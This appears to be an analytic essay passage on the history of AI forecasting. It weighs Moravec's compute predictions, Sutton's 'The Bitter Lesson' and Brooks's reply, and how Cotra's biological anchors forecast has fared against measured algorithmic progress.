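Moravec largely withdrew from public life after the early 2000s. In 2026 he gave an interview to the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans for a *New York* magazine profile, published in July. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that Moravec considered AI more or less on schedule. He also said that his disagreement with McCarthy was the main reason he wrote books and spoke in public.

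But Moravec had not expected neural networks to be what made the hardware useful. He had imagined that engineers would design an advanced robot's mind in modules and write each module's abilities and limits into it. In the 1980s Hinton was developing neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec, like most of his colleagues, did not take them seriously. Because the networks imitated the form of a brain that nobody understood, he compared them to cargo cults, in which islanders built bamboo control towers and waited for aeroplanes to land. According to Infobae, he was astonished that Hinton's "silly ideas", as he called them, could pass Turing's test practically overnight.

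Moravec was right in the dispute of 1976 that researchers needed far more computing power, but McCarthy was right that they also needed an idea they did not have, so it is hard to say that Moravec won. McCarthy called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions were already known "simply false". Moravec could have seen the solution that eventually worked by walking down the corridor, but he would not have recognised it.

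According to Infobae, the profile makes a related criticism. It calls Moravec's method crude because he used rough estimates of past computing power and a doubtful figure for the brain, then extended Moore's law, even though computing power has grown unevenly. It still calls his emphasis on computing power brilliant and says his prediction proved correct.

That last judgement is early, since it concerns a forecast for 2028. The same book had the opposite reputation a few years before. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used *Mind Children* as an example of a failed forecast and gave its date for human-level AI as 2010. Scott Alexander repeated the date on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in February 2022, according to Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec*, an index of the blog. Readers objected that 2010 was only the date for the $10 million supercomputer. An archive of predictions at Elon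 University quotes Moravec in *Wired* in 1995 as expecting that by around 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. A reader can make him look prescient or foolish by choosing among these dates, and the choice seems to have followed how people felt about AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two verdicts.

### Right by accident?

Samuel Albanie, a researcher who tests AI systems, describes a "Compute Theory of Everything" in *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay. While working on computer vision at Oxford, he spent months designing networks with carefully chosen built-in assumptions. In early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute beat them, which shocked him and converted him to Moravec's view. He now ranks Moravec's remark that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware among the most consequential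 sentences in the field's literature, and says that people who bet against Moravec have tended to miss the big trends.

Albanie's experience is good evidence that compute mattered in his field by 2021. It is weaker evidence about what a reader of the essay should have concluded in 1976, before any of that had happened. His retelling also leaves out the forecast of about ten years, which turned out to be wrong.

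Gwern Branwen, a writer who has long argued that larger networks would keep improving, prepared questions for Moravec before the interview. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026) credits him with a remarkably accurate prediction, but also asks what his forecasts underweighted most and what evidence a reader in 1988 should have looked for before believing him. Gwern also published a revised list by the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, which includes a sharper question about which part of the forecast was right and which part was "accidentally right".

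Moravec apparently gives luck some of the credit, as Huxiu reports him saying that sometimes one just gets lucky. Exponential growth also helped him. If computing becomes a hundred times cheaper every decade, a hundredfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only ten years. With 10^12 operations per second instead of his 10^14, his forecast of about 2030 becomes 2020, and with Sandberg's 10^16 it becomes 2040. Almost any estimate in the published range gives a date that somebody in 2026 could call roughly right. The near agreement between Moravec's date and recent progress is therefore weak evidence for his estimate for the brain, but much better evidence for his view that prices would keep falling for fifty years.

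The other difficulty is that people remember Moravec partly because later events supported his view. They have mostly forgotten the other hardware optimists of the time, or at least that part of their work. I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but people now cite his paper for other ideas. The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project came close to their target for speed but got few of the applications they wanted. Danny Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt in 1994. In the 1990s Hugo de Garis, working in Kyoto, planned to use special chips to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, but he never got near it. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later funded a very large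 project that he led, but it did not produce such a brain.

Even the famous optimists benefit from selective quotation. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* praises the inventor Ray Kurzweil for seeing that cheaper electronics would make many uses of AI practical. In the same interview, he also expected most software to be intelligent by the end of the 1990s.

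A funder in 1990 who trusted people who emphasised hardware would still have had to choose among Moravec, Hillis, de Garis and the Japanese planners without knowing who would look good in 2026. Some of the others were working on the wrong kind of program, but so was Moravec, by his own account. His advantage was that he could be wrong about the program and still be right about the price of computing.

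### "The Bitter Lesson" as history

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known retrospective argument for computing power in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that over 70 years of research, general methods that make use of computation had ultimately proved the most effective, by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and search or learning on a much larger scale eventually does better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

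Sutton's four examples all come from fields where methods based on computation had already won. He knew this when he chose them, so they illustrate his claim without testing it. The Fifth Generation project would have been a harder test. It relied on logical inference, a general method and a form of search, which Sutton recommends alongside learning. Yet much faster inference did not bring the results the planners wanted.

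One of Sutton's examples also fits his argument less well than he remembered. He described a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s in which statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Harpy, which won the contest, inherited its single large network from the statistical Dragon system. But it needed less computation than its more elaborate rival, Hearsay-II, and its designers supplied the grammar and pronunciations by hand. Statistical learning took over speech recognition during the following two decades. Sutton seems to have attributed that later result to the earlier contest, which is an easy mistake to make in hindsight.

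Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, answered Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" within days in an essay called "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, so human knowledge had gone into the network's structure rather than into hand-written rules. People also had to design the training and collect huge datasets, which children do not need. He added that Moore's law was slowing and that the brain runs on about 20 watts. He thought researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

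Brooks was right about the history, and AlexNet is a good example, because the altered pictures, the layers with shared connections and the new units were all human ideas. But Sutton's essay has done better as advice for the future. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tried transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of pictures, on image recognition. The transformers did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. Sutton published before this result, so he could not have chosen the case for its outcome, and it went much as he would have expected. The slowing of Moore's law mattered less than Brooks suggested because companies spent more money.

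The word "ultimately" still makes the lesson hard to refute, because whenever handmade knowledge wins, a supporter can say that computation will win later. McCarthy could likewise always reply that nobody had found the efficient program yet. The word also leaves the length of the wait open. A researcher who began following Sutton's advice in 1960 would have had to wait through Moravec's entire one-MIPS plateau for the machines that justified it, which might have taken longer than the researcher's career.

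### Judging Cotra's forecast

Few people now working on AI remember the arguments of 1976, but many took part in a similar dispute over a 2020 forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety, had asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. Like Moravec, she started from biology. She made several guesses at the compute needed to train such a system, for example from the brain's computing power and the length of the tasks the system would have to learn. She then took a weighted average and calculated when companies could afford that much compute. Her central estimate was the early 2050s.

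Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the method could not work. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the biological figures had no bearing on the date. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant, and he thought human-level AI would probably arrive before Cotra's date. He cited Moravec's 1988 forecast as an example of how this kind of argument fails.

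By 2026 most people in this debate expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander asked what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast, relying on a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's forecast and in a later version by Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Both versions assumed that effective compute (compute times algorithmic efficiency) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and the price of computing. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 30 percent a year and Epoch AI put at 200 percent.

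The size of the effect is easy to check. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve powers of ten.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Algorithms improve at the rate Hernandez and Brown measured | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Everything at Epoch AI's rates | 10.7-fold | 12 |

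(Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing at the same rate.) The hardware-based forecast was nearly right about hardware. Most of its error came from its figure for algorithms, and correcting that figure alone removes nine of the ten years of difference.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which found that the compute needed to reach the same accuracy halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow task with a clear score, and human-level AI is neither. Her argument was sensible, and the table shows that using the measured rate without adjustment would still have left most of the error.

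Alexander's explanation also has a weakness, because the threefold figure comes from studies whose method is disputed. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gain from better algorithms appears only as compute grows, some of what Crox counted as an error about ideas was an effect of larger machines, and the 2026 review may itself need revising.

Alexander also gives critics credit that depends on hindsight. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued mainly that Cotra's model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue, an objection that Alexander thinks has not mattered. But Nostalgebraist had also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and Alexander now considers this the important point. A reader in 2022 would have had no reason to pick it out from the critics' other points. Marius Hobbhahn,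 another AI safety researcher, had a better claim to foresight because he predicted faster algorithmic progress and said that Cotra should have used a range of values for it rather than a single value, though he had two more years of data than she did.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that no new approach has overturned the calculation. Models that reason at length before answering appeared in 2024, and others could reasonably count them as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky had not said in advance how large a change would count, so both readings are possible.

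A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have fixed Cotra's date in advance, so that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. As evidence, the commenter cited her later decision to move her date in the same direction as opinion around her. She said the change came mostly from thinking and discussion rather than new events. Someone replied in her defence that she had used the only direct study of algorithmic progress in machine learning available at the time and had got nearly everything else right. The commenter answered that her update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, which gave her room to choose. Another participant said that he had often tried to correct forecasts for people's supposed motives, and had found such corrections easy to justify but misleading in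 practice.

Human-level AI in Cotra's sense had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he could compare her forecast only with newer forecasts and with trends since 2020. If it has still not arrived by 2045, her original date will look far better than it did in 2026.
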